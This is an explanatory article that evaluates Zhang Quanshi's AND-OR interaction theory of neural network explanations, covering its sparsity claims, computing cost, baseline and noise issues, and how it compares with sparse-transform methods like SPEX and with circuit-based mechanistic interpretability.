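# Zhang Quanshi's interaction theory of neural networks: criticisms and comparison with mechanistic interpretability

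## What does the interaction theory claim, and what has been shown for it?

A neural network uses millions or billions of numerical weights to turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a score. People can't tell from the weights why an input got a particular score, so the field of explainable AI looks for the reasons in other ways. Zhang Quanshi, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who publishes as Quanshi Zhang, leads a group in this field that writes the network's score on a single input as a sum of effects called interactions. Each interaction is the effect of a particular set of words, image patches or other parts of the input. The group claims that a few dozen interactions are usually enough to account for the score, and that the network uses these patterns to reach its answer.

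### AND interactions and universal matching

The method first divides the input into n parts, called input variables, such as ten words of a prompt or nine regions of a face. The researchers mask a variable by replacing it with a baseline value meant to carry no information. Each variable can be either present or masked, so there are 2^n masked states. The researchers run the network on each state and record one number, usually the log odds of the correct class or of a particular next word.

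An AND interaction is an effect that appears only when every variable in a set S is present. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, measured it with the Harsanyi dividend, which the game theorist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963 to measure what a coalition of players adds beyond its smaller groupings:

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u(T)

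Here u(T) is the output with only the variables in T unmasked, minus the output with everything masked. The order of the interaction is the number of variables in S. The alternating signs subtract what the smaller subsets of S already account for.

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose a network's score for the meaning "beginner" is 0 with both words masked, 1 with either word alone and 4 with both. Each word has an effect of 1, and the pair has an additional effect of 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The three effects add up to the full score of 4.

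The same addition works on every masked state. The effects of every set whose members are all present add up to the network's output on that state minus its output on the fully masked input. The group calls this universal matching. It can be proved by substituting the definition of I into the sum and collecting the terms for each output u(L). If L is missing any of the variables present in the state, its terms cancel because an alternating sum of binomial coefficients is zero, which leaves only the output on the state itself.

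That argument would hold equally for a table of random numbers, because the formula simply converts 2^n outputs into 2^n effects and back. On a network trained to spot advertisements in television news, Ren, Li and colleagues report a matching error of about 10^−11 for their method, against 130.8 for Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a score among single inputs. That comparison checks the algebra but provides no evidence about the network. Li and Zhang concede the general worry that the effects might be "just a mathematical game without clear meanings".

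The empirical claim, called sparsity, is that only a few of the 2^n interactions are salient, meaning that their strength exceeds a chosen threshold, often 5% of the strongest one. Ren, Li and colleagues found that 10 to 100 interactions could approximate the output of most of the text, image and tabular models they tried. They also checked whether the formula recovers patterns known in advance. For functions such as y = x1x3 + x3x4x5 + x4x6, in which each product of zero-or-one variables is an AND, the strongest interactions exactly matched the true patterns, while the Shapley interaction index, an older measure, reached an overlap of 0.61. The exact match was guaranteed because the formula inverts sums of products. Networks trained to imitate hand-built AND-OR functions are a better test, and on two of them the overlap was 0.97 and 0.98.

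### OR interactions and the learned split

Some evidence is interchangeable. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to signal a bad review. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, defined the OR interaction for such cases, as an effect that appears when at least one variable in a set is present:

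I_or(S) = −Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N∖T)

where v(N∖T) is the output with the variables in T masked and all the others present.

AND interactions can also express an OR, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of variables. For two zero-or-one variables, "x1 or x2" equals x1 + x2 − x1x2, which is three AND effects. For ten variables, the same expansion has a term for every non-empty subset, so one OR interaction becomes 1,023 non-zero AND interactions, each of them +1 or −1. Describing a network that recognises sky from any one of ten blue patches would therefore take 1,023 AND interactions but only one OR interaction.

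Either kind of interaction alone can match any network exactly, so the technical note by Li and Zhang lets an optimiser mix the two. For each masked state, it splits the output v into ½v + γ, which AND interactions account for, and ½v − γ, which OR interactions account for. The optimiser adjusts the γ values, one per masked state, to minimise the sum of the absolute sizes of all the effects. This penalty, also used in the Lasso method, pushes many effects to zero. In the original note, the optimiser may also alter each output by up to 5% of the gap between the full and the fully masked output. The learned split and the penalty remain in the group's 2026 papers, including *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, which concerns fine-tuning.

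A list of only fifty or a hundred effects means that the outputs themselves have structure, because the penalty could not make the list that short on its own. With ten words, the optimiser has a lot of freedom, since it can use 2,046 candidate effects to account for 1,023 outputs. But if the outputs were random numbers, matching them exactly would still take at least 1,023 effects, and the small permitted error would not bring that down to fifty.

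The outputs and the penalty don't always determine which effects end up on the list. For example, AND effects of 1 for "green", 1 for "hand" and 2 for the pair reproduce the "green hand" outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 4. So do an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of 3, both on the pair. Each list has a total size of 4, so the penalty is the same for both, although only the first has a separate effect for each word.

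In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (2024), Chen, Lou and colleagues found this ambiguity in BERT, a language model from 2018. They ran the optimiser twice on the same film-review sentence, from different starting values, and kept the 100 strongest interactions of each kind. The two results overlapped by only 21%. Starting every run from zero, as the technical note recommends, makes the answer repeatable but not unique. Chen and colleagues instead extract interactions from several networks at once and favour those the networks share.

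So, given the chosen words and baseline values, the list is short mostly because of the network, but which interactions are on it depends partly on the fitting. This is a problem for the group's stronger claim, that the interactions on the list are the network's inference patterns.

### The sparsity theorem

The group also has a theoretical argument that sparsity is to be expected. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, derive it from three conditions:

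1. No interaction involves more than M variables, where M is smaller than n.
2. The output is monotonic on average. Taken over all masked states with m variables present, the mean output never falls as m grows.
3. The mean output does not collapse under masking. With m′ variables present it is at least (m′/m)^p times the mean output with m present, for some positive constant p.

If p is 1, hiding half the words lowers the mean output by at most half. In the "green hand" example, the mean output is 1 with one word visible and 4 with both, which requires a p of 2.

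The proof starts from the mean output with m variables present. By universal matching, this is a weighted sum of totals A(1), A(2) and so on, where A(k) is the sum of all effects of order k. Conditions 2 and 3 keep the mean outputs between zero and a power of n, which limits each total to the order of n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the sample. The proof then uses the limit on each total to limit the number of effects above the threshold. This works if most effects of the same order have the same sign, but if positive and negative effects cancel, there can be many large effects even when their total is small.

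None of the three conditions rules out cancellation. Ren, Gao and colleagues account for it with a ratio η, the net total of an order's effects divided by the total of their absolute sizes, and their bound grows as η shrinks. When η is measured, however, the bound for each order reduces to the total absolute strength of its interactions divided by the threshold, a limit that holds for any list of numbers. The theorem does add a growth rate. If there is little cancellation and p is small, the number of salient interactions rises like a low power of n, while the number of possible ones doubles with every added word.

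The tests used the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. The prompts were 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, each cut off just before a meaningful word that the model had to predict. Ten meaningful words per prompt served as input variables, and the rest of the text stayed in place. The researchers dropped prompts on which the model predicted a filler word such as "the" or the ten words raised the score too little. They set M at nine, so the first condition excluded only the interaction containing all ten words. The measured p lay between about 0.9 and 1.5.

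| Ren, Gao and colleagues | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that meet the monotonicity condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Mean number of salient interactions in those samples | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Mean upper bound | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |
| Mean number of salient interactions where the condition fails | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

Of 1,024 possible interactions, about 30 to 50 were salient. These counts cover only AND interactions, so the learned split cannot explain them, although the researchers first used an optimiser to remove small errors from the outputs. For comparison, ten single words and their 45 pairs make 55 interactions. The bound is about six or seven times the measured count, too loose to predict it. The samples in the bottom row, which break the monotonicity condition, have more salient interactions, but still few, so something the theorem does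 not capture keeps the number low.

Ren, Gao and colleagues themselves list exceptions: outputs with random noise, periodic functions, large ORs described in AND terms, and parity. In the parity case, the output is 1 when an odd number of variables is present and 0 when the number is even. A single variable has an effect of 1, a pair has an effect of 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and three variables have an effect of 4. An interaction of order k has a size of 2^(k−1), with alternating sign. With ten variables, the effects reach −512, all 1,023 are non-zero, and 386 of them exceed 5% of the strongest. The mean output alternates between 0 and 1 as variables are restored one at a time, so it falls at every second step, which breaks the monotonicity condition.

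The researchers also trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. It classified all 1,000 training strings correctly, and its p was between 9.9 and 19.7. They set this task aside as untypical of classification. Their reasoning is fair for sentiment or object recognition, but less reassuring for arithmetic or formal logic, where changing one symbol can reverse the answer.

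### Newer models

OPT, LLaMA and Aquila date from 2022 and 2023 and are weak by present standards. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, again with ten words each, for models including Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) reports average counts between 10.2 and 79.1, depending on the model, for image classifiers, a point-cloud classifier and language models of up to about 14 billion parameters. In these tests, the number of salient interactions stayed roughly stable as models grew.

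These counts are not comparable with the older ones, since they include OR interactions and allow different errors. But they do suggest that sparsity is not limited to the first three language models. Lou and colleagues left out larger and closed models because of the computation required, so it is unknown whether sparsity holds in frontier models.

Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt each network's outputs using only its 100 strongest interactions and obtained an R² of 0.997 over all masked states (1 is a perfect fit). This is much better evidence than universal matching, because 100 interactions cannot reproduce a thousand arbitrary outputs. The result would be easier to judge if compared with the R² of a model that has one effect per word and no interactions.

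The same paper drops the theory's cap on order and replaces the third condition with smoothness, which allows the gain in mean output from adding a variable to change only slightly from one addition to the next. The argument for sparsity is still only partly proved, because it relies on measurements of cancellation. The cancellation ratio η averaged 0.376 on language models and 0.247 on image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived its distribution from theory.

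### Do the same interactions recur?

A short list of salient interactions could still be an accident of one input. Li and Zhang reasoned that real patterns should recur on other inputs of the same class and in other networks trained for the same task, and should consistently raise or consistently lower the score. They tested this on small networks trained on tabular data, handwritten digits, faces with and without eyeglasses, and 3D models of motorbikes. Each sample had 20 to 80 salient interactions.

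To test whether interactions recur across samples, they collected the interactions that were most often salient within a class into a dictionary and measured what share of each sample's salient interactions it covered. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 entries covered more than 60% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues report that a dictionary of 100 covered 83.0% on faces and 68.7% on motorbikes, both divided into nine parts. Nine parts allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so a dictionary of 100 drawn at random would cover only about a tenth. The result depends on the experimenters having labelled the parts by hand so that "left eye" or "front wheel" meant the same thing in every sample, an alignment that free text lacks.

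Li and Zhang found that between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another, with the higher figures for the strongest interactions. Randomly chosen sets with the same number of interactions overlapped by less than 5%. This is a rather weak control, because most subsets of a ten-variable input contain four or more variables, while salient interactions may mostly involve one or two. A fairer control would have drawn random sets with the same mix of interaction sizes as the salient ones.

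Their third test measures what they call discrimination power. For each interaction, they counted the samples of one class in which its effect was positive and those in which it was negative, and took the larger share. The average was usually above 0.8, where an even split would give 0.5. This shows that an interaction tends to push in the same direction within a class, which is weaker than showing that it distinguishes between classes. An interaction that is salient in only one sample also automatically scores 1, although weighting by frequency reduces this problem.

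The most persuasive evidence in the paper comes from networks that Li and Zhang deliberately trained badly. On a dataset of wireless signal strengths, they assigned random labels to a growing share of the training samples, and in a separate run they added increasing noise to the inputs. Coverage by the dictionary and consistency of direction both fell. Universal matching holds for these networks as well as for properly trained ones, so an artefact of the algebra alone would not be expected to change with the labels. In a third experiment, they recoloured bird photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained on these pictures could classify by colour, and interactions among several patches became relatively weak.

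Later results showed that interactions recur only partly across networks. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of one dataset. After 256 passes through the data, the two networks shared 42.7% of the positive interaction effect and 31.6% of the negative. The shared portion was highest for single patches, at more than 70%, and fell to 32.75% for interactions among six patches.

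Lou and colleagues found that pairs of language models predicting the same next word shared only 2 to 22 interactions per prompt, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one model. The shared interactions were stronger and mostly raised the score of the predicted word, while the others largely cancelled each other. For pairs of the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score by a measure that compares the two groups after cancellation. Lou and colleagues read the unshared majority as something like noise. If so, most entries on a typical list of salient interactions are not meaningful patterns, and the claim that a network reasons with interactions applies to only a small number per prompt.

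## How do computing cost and masking choices affect the results?

Exactly extracting the interactions among n input variables takes 2^n runs of the network, so researchers can only do it for a few variables at a time. The interaction effects also depend on the baseline value used to mask variables and on small errors in the network's outputs.

### The cost of exact extraction

Ten variables take 1,024 runs, twenty take about a million, and 100 take about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion runs a second, 100 variables would take about 40 trillion years. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports an average of 30 to 50 seconds per sample for the few words it analyses. Each extra word doubles the number of runs, so ten more words would take roughly 9 to 14 hours, and twenty more would take at least a year.

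According to the paper's appendix on limitations, the computation required is exponential in the worst case, but researchers can use approximation algorithms from other groups, treat phrases or sentences as single variables, or analyse only a few salient words. The paper's experiments use the last approach, though its pseudocode still loops over every subset of the chosen words. Chen and colleagues similarly analysed only a few important image patches, which were labelled by hand.

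The words left out of the analysis stay in the prompt on every run, which changes the measured effects of the chosen words. According to the technical note by Li and Zhang, if word i is always present, the measured effect of a set S is I(S) + I(S ∪ {i}).

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a BERT model treats "never" and "fails" as negative separately but as strongly positive together. Suppose "fails" has an effect of −1 and the pair has an effect of 3. If "never" is one of the fixed words, which stay unmasked, the analysis adds the two effects and gives "fails" an effect of 2, so the word looks positive on its own. In a 100-word prompt with ten chosen words and the other 90 fixed, every reported effect is a sum of 2^90 effects from the full prompt.

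The result correctly describes how the output depends on those ten words while the other ninety stay in place. But a perfect match on all 1,024 masked states doesn't show that ten words are enough, since none of those states masks any of the other ninety. The fine-tuning paper argues that ten usually are enough, because language models "attend to only a small number of salient text segments". A direct test of this would be to mask the unselected words and measure how much the output changes.

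Grouping words into single variables covers the whole prompt but hides the separate effects within each group. If "never fails" is one variable, its effect is the sum of the two single-word effects and the pair effect, so the reversal of meaning is no longer listed separately. Sentences can be sensible units for a question about a long document, but they are too coarse to show whether a "not" affected the network's output.

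### Finding interactions with fewer runs

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators have developed algorithms that look for the large interactions without trying every mask. The first, the Sparse Möbius Transform, comes from *Learning to Understand*. (Möbius coefficients are another name for AND interactions.) It has four steps:

1. Run the network on a small, structured set of masks and apply the interaction formula to those outputs alone. This gives a short list of totals, each of which adds up the effects of many different sets of variables.
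2. Look for totals that contain only one non-zero effect. If few effects are non-zero, there will be many such totals.
3. Repeat the runs with some extra variables masked. If a total drops to zero, at least one of those variables belongs to the interaction; if it stays the same, none of them does. Several such tests identify all the members.
4. Subtract each effect found from the other totals that include it. Some of these then contain only one effect themselves, and the search continues.

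The third step borrows from group testing, which began as a way to screen pooled blood samples for syphilis. If K effects are non-zero and none involves more than t variables, the number of runs grows in proportion to K × t × log n. In simulations with 1,000 variables and 100 non-zero effects, the algorithm recovered every effect exactly. Both the simulations and the proof assume that the effects are distributed at random among the possible sets, which may not be true of real text.

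Real networks also have many small effects that are not quite zero. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because AND interactions amplify small errors. SPEX instead uses Fourier coefficients, each of which measures how much the output depends on whether an odd or even number of the variables in a set is present. The search is broadly the same, but it now identifies the members of a set from changes of sign, and an error-correcting code allows for some wrong signs.

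The researchers tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model. They measured R² on 10,000 random masks per review and compared SPEX with LIME, which gives each word one effect and has no interactions.

| Words in review | Runs | Coefficients kept | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 16–31 | 21,504 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
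| 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

For a ten-word input, trying all 1,024 masks takes less computation than SPEX. SPEX starts to need less at about 15 words, and the difference soon becomes enormous. But its accuracy falls with length, and it keeps fewer coefficients for the longest reviews than for the shortest, probably because the search misses more interactions in long reviews rather than because they contain fewer.

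The LIME column also makes the high R² values reported for Zhang's method less impressive. On short reviews, single words alone reach 0.83, which leaves only 0.17 for interactions to explain.

Question answering was harder. With the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX reached an R² of 0.48 to 0.67 on DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic over paragraphs, and 0.57 to 0.87 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. On HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, a model with every interaction of up to four sentences reached 0.84, while on film reviews of 8 to 15 words, pairs alone were enough for 0.96. Interactions among only a few words or sentences may therefore account for less of the output when a task involves several steps, although the HotpotQA and film review tests also used different models and measured different outputs.

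SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so it can also analyse closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem of about fifty words, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which they read as a sign that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. Someone who chose ten words from the problem in advance could easily have left out one of those four.

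*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by about another factor of ten. It masks variables at random, trains decision trees to predict the network's outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The method was tested with 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs for n variables, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 variables. On inputs of up to 512 words, its fit was about 15% to 25% better than that of a model with no interactions.

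Decision trees suit the task because when many inputs interact, smaller subsets of them usually interact too. For the strongest interactions SPEX found, more than 80% of the subsets with one fewer input were also among the strongest. In simulations without this pattern, the trees did worse.

### Can these methods confirm sparsity?

All these algorithms assume sparsity, so the short lists they produce are not independent evidence for it. The SPEX paper warns that the method can fail without sparsity. There are two ways to check the assumption.

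One approach is to calculate every effect for inputs just small enough to allow it. Kang and colleagues (2024) did this with about 20 variables for a breast cancer classifier and two language models. A few thousand of the roughly one million possible AND interactions gave an R² close to 1. That is less than 1%, which supports sparsity, but it is far more than the 50 to 150 interactions that Zhang's group reports for ten words. The two counts use different criteria, and Zhang's includes OR interactions. Even so, a person could read through a hundred interactions but hardly several thousand.

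The other check, used for both SPEX and ProxySPEX, is to predict outputs on masks that the algorithm has not used. This works for inputs of any length, but random masks hide about half the variables. For a 100-word prompt, about 96% of random masks leave between 40 and 60 words visible, so a good R² is weak evidence of accuracy on nearly complete prompts. Butler and colleagues partly address this by removing the most influential variables from the full input. Removing the variables chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen without interactions.

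A short list of Fourier coefficients can become a long list of AND interactions. For example, converting a single coefficient for five variables produces 31 AND effects and a constant. SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore show that long inputs can often be described compactly, but not that Zhang's AND-OR list would be equally compact.

### The choice of baseline value

The baseline can change the interactions even when the network and the input stay the same. For example, the function f = x1 × x2 outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). The table shows the results of applying the AND formula with four baseline values.

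| Baseline | Constant | x1 alone | x2 alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effects in each row add up to 1 and match the function exactly on that row's four masked states. With a baseline of 0, the function appears to be a pure AND. With 0.5, each variable also has an individual effect, and with −1 those individual effects are negative. The formula defines an interaction relative to a baseline, so the claim that a network "encodes" an interaction is incomplete unless the baseline is given.

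A real network has no obvious equivalent of zero. The fine-tuning paper replaces a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with a baseline vector. SPEX uses a token for unknown words and blurs image patches. Other researchers delete the words.

Masked inputs may also look nothing like the training data. Shapley values have the same problem because they also require outputs on partial inputs. If a network was trained on complete sentences, its output may change because of the gaps themselves, and the formula then attributes that change to the words. With ten input variables, 638 of the 1,024 possible masked states hide at least five.

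Even the simplest effects depend on such states. The AND effect of a single word is the output with only that word visible, minus the output with all ten words masked. The OR effect of a single word is the output on the full input minus the output with only that word masked, so it comes from much more natural inputs. The learned split between AND and OR effects mixes evidence from both kinds of input.

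In the 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues mention an alternative, averaging over likely values of the hidden words. This keeps the inputs realistic but creates a different error. Suppose a network uses only x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. When x1 is hidden, its value can be inferred from x2, so the method assigns x2 an effect even though the network ignores it.

In their paper on the sparsity theorem, Ren and colleagues defend masking by arguing that partly hidden inputs are common in real classification tasks and that a well-trained network should handle them. This argument is reasonable for photographs, where one object often blocks another, but less convincing for text, since people rarely write sentences with half the important words missing.

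### Learning the baseline from sparsity

The group addresses the baseline problem by learning the baseline values. According to Ren and colleagues, earlier work by the group used the sparsity of interactions to define the best baseline for Shapley values. The idea has some appeal because, in the example above, a baseline of 0.5 breaks one simple pattern into three effects, while a baseline of 0 keeps it as one.

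But sparsity alone isn't enough to choose the right baseline. A baseline of 1, which is the input itself, leaves no interactions because masking no longer changes anything. The penalty that the group uses for the AND-OR split, the sum of the absolute effects, is also lower for a baseline of 0.5 than for 0. Leaving out the constant, the sum is 1 for a baseline of 0, 0.75 for 0.5 and 0 for 1. Any method that chooses the baseline by sparsity needs another rule to keep it away from the input, and that rule affects which interactions appear.

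The reasoning also becomes circular if researchers choose the baseline that gives the shortest list of interactions, because the list's shortness is then no longer evidence about the network. They would need to test the baseline on something it was not tuned for, such as whether the interactions recur on new inputs or match patterns deliberately built into a network. In the Berkeley results, SPEX found compact descriptions using ordinary unknown-word tokens and blurring, so sparsity in general is unlikely to be just a product of learned baselines, though this doesn't show that any particular list of interactions is correct.

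### Noise in high-order interactions

Computing the AND effect of a set S requires adding and subtracting 2^|S| outputs. If each output contains an independent error with variance σ², the variance of the effect is 2^|S|σ². The typical error is therefore 1.4σ for a single word, 5.7σ for five words and 32σ for ten. Chen and colleagues prove the variance formula and describe this growth in error as a limitation of the definition. They also cite earlier work by the group in which adding different small amounts of noise to an input could produce completely different high-order interactions.

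Even small errors can add many false interactions to the list. Suppose σ is 0.5% of the strongest interaction and the errors are normally distributed. With ten words, the variance formula implies that errors alone would push about 140 of the 1,023 AND effects over the usual 5% threshold. Nearly all of these would involve five or more words, and about half would be positive and half negative. Lou and colleagues found similar, largely cancelling interactions in only one of two language models, but the resemblance doesn't prove that those interactions were noise.

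SPEX reduces the problem by using Fourier coefficients, each of which is an average over masked states, so errors shrink. Converting all the coefficients back into AND effects would restore the full variance of 2^|S|σ². The benefit comes from discarding the small coefficients first, which again relies on sparsity. Kang and colleagues explain the weakness of their own earlier algorithm by writing that this amplification of errors limits the practicality of AND interactions. They also cite Zhang's group in support of sparsity.

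Zhang's group handles noise by letting the optimiser add a small error term to each output. This term was originally capped at 5% of the gap between the outputs for the unmasked and fully masked inputs. The cap was lowered to 2% in the paper by Chen and colleagues and to 1% in the fine-tuning paper.

This step is justified because small fluctuations in the output can produce large interactions. Suppose a network's output rises by 1% of that gap when an even number of ten words is present and falls by the same amount when the number is odd. The formula turns this fluctuation into a ten-word interaction about ten times the size of the gap. Removing the fluctuation makes the list of interactions far easier to read and hardly affects the predicted outputs.

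The interactions therefore no longer match the network exactly, a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness that Li and Zhang acknowledge. The optimisation also does not separate errors from weak but real patterns. It removes whatever makes the list shorter, and high-order interactions are the easiest to remove because small changes to many outputs can alter them so much. If the cleaned results contain few high-order interactions, the cleaning may be part of the reason. Researchers could find out how much it contributes by repeating the analysis without the error terms, and by measuring the actual noise before setting the cap.

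## Do interactions reveal internal mechanisms, as circuits are meant to?

Zhang's group describes interactions as the patterns a network uses to reach its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which internal parts and steps produce that answer, and they describe these with circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Interactions are calculated only from the network's outputs on masked inputs, so it is doubtful that they can identify those parts and steps.

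### How researchers find and test circuits

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between word positions, and a part called the MLP, which contains thousands of neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a given input. Circuit research usually has three steps:

1. Choose the internal units to study, called features. Single neurons are the simplest choice, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each entry stands for one concept.
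2. Estimate how strongly each feature affects the output and the other features. The estimate usually comes from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly.
3. Remove or rescale the chosen features, run the network again and check whether the output changes as the proposed circuit predicts.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program selected 257 of the model's about 459,000 MLP neurons because they had large estimated contributions to the output. From these, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations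 in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Rescaling changed the top answer for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, a word that isn't in the question. A list of interactions could not include that step, because it contains only combinations of parts of the prompt. The rest of the circuit is less certain. Choosing neurons for their meaningful descriptions favours a neat explanation and leaves the other 234 neurons unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

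They also ran a more systematic test on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents", using two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average activation, and should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit's own units are set to their averages and, despite the name, should be close to 0. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Because the average activation is a stand-in value, circuit tests have their own version of the baseline problem.

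### Different mechanisms with identical interactions

Two networks that give the same outputs on all masked states have the same interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently. For example, suppose network A computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and network B computes x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each network has one ReLU unit, and removing it means setting its output to zero.

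| x1 | x2 | A | B | A without its ReLU unit | B without its ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Networks A and B both compute AND. With a baseline of zero, each has a single interaction, a pair effect of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But the unit in A is active when both inputs are present, while the unit in B is active when x2 is present without x1, and cancels x2's contribution. Removing the unit leaves an output of 0 in A and x2 in B. Anyone editing either network would need to know this, and the interaction doesn't reveal it.

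Choosing a different input can distinguish A from B. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, for instance, A outputs 0 and B outputs 0.5. But no input or baseline can distinguish the networks x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) and x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), even though removing the ReLU unit leaves x1 in the first and x2 in the second. Both networks always output the smaller of x1 and x2.

The objection applies equally to the group's current method. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, both from 2026, still compute interactions from output scores. The learned split between AND and OR effects adds no information about the network's internals, because the optimiser uses the same scores.

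The group's own theory also suggests that interactions reveal little about internal mechanisms. In their paper on the sparsity theorem, Ren and colleagues attribute sparse interactions essentially to "the property of the task", rather than to the network's architecture or to sparsity in its parameters or intermediate features. This makes the theorem more general, but it also means that finding a short list of interactions reveals little about how a particular network works inside. Ren and colleagues aimed to explain how the score changes across masked inputs, and interactions can do that, but calling them patterns "encoded by" the network suggests that they also describe its internal workings.

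A description of behaviour can still be correct and useful. Masking is an intervention on the input, so the pair effect in A and B correctly predicts that deleting either input will change the answer from 1 to 0. Such a prediction may be enough for someone checking whether a loan model relies on an applicant's postcode together with their age. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the advantage of mechanistic explanations is that they reveal ways to manipulate and control a system that descriptive explanations do not.

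### Interactions at intermediate layers

Zhang's group has also tried to look inside the network. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) froze the trained network and, for each layer, trained a linear classifier to do the network's own task using only that layer's activations. They then extracted AND and OR interactions from each classifier's scores in the usual way.

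This gave them a list for each layer, which they compared with the list for the final output. They measured the share of the final interaction strength that a layer already had. They also measured the share of the layer's own strength that had disappeared by the final output, which they called redundancy. They applied these measures to image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, and to the language models BERT and DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews.

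In most of these networks, early and middle layers already had most of the final interactions, along with many that later vanished. This redundancy usually rose and then fell. In the image classifier ResNet-20, nearly all the interactions that later layers dropped were among many variables. These were also the least stable when Cheng and colleagues added slight noise to the input. Interactions among many variables also tended to appear late, and even in later layers they had only part of their final strength.

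These results describe what a linear classifier can read out at each layer. They don't identify the neurons responsible or show that later layers use the same information. For example, in toy network A, a linear classifier can recover AND from the ReLU unit alone, while in network B it can do so by subtracting the unit from x2. A layer-wise analysis could therefore report the same pair interaction inside both networks.

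Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may pick up information the original network doesn't use. They answer that their study is partly about such redundant features, which later layers discard. But an interaction that disappears from the list may have been useless from the start, or later layers may have used it to compute something else. To find out which, they would need to change the activations that the classifier reads and measure the effect on the network's final output.

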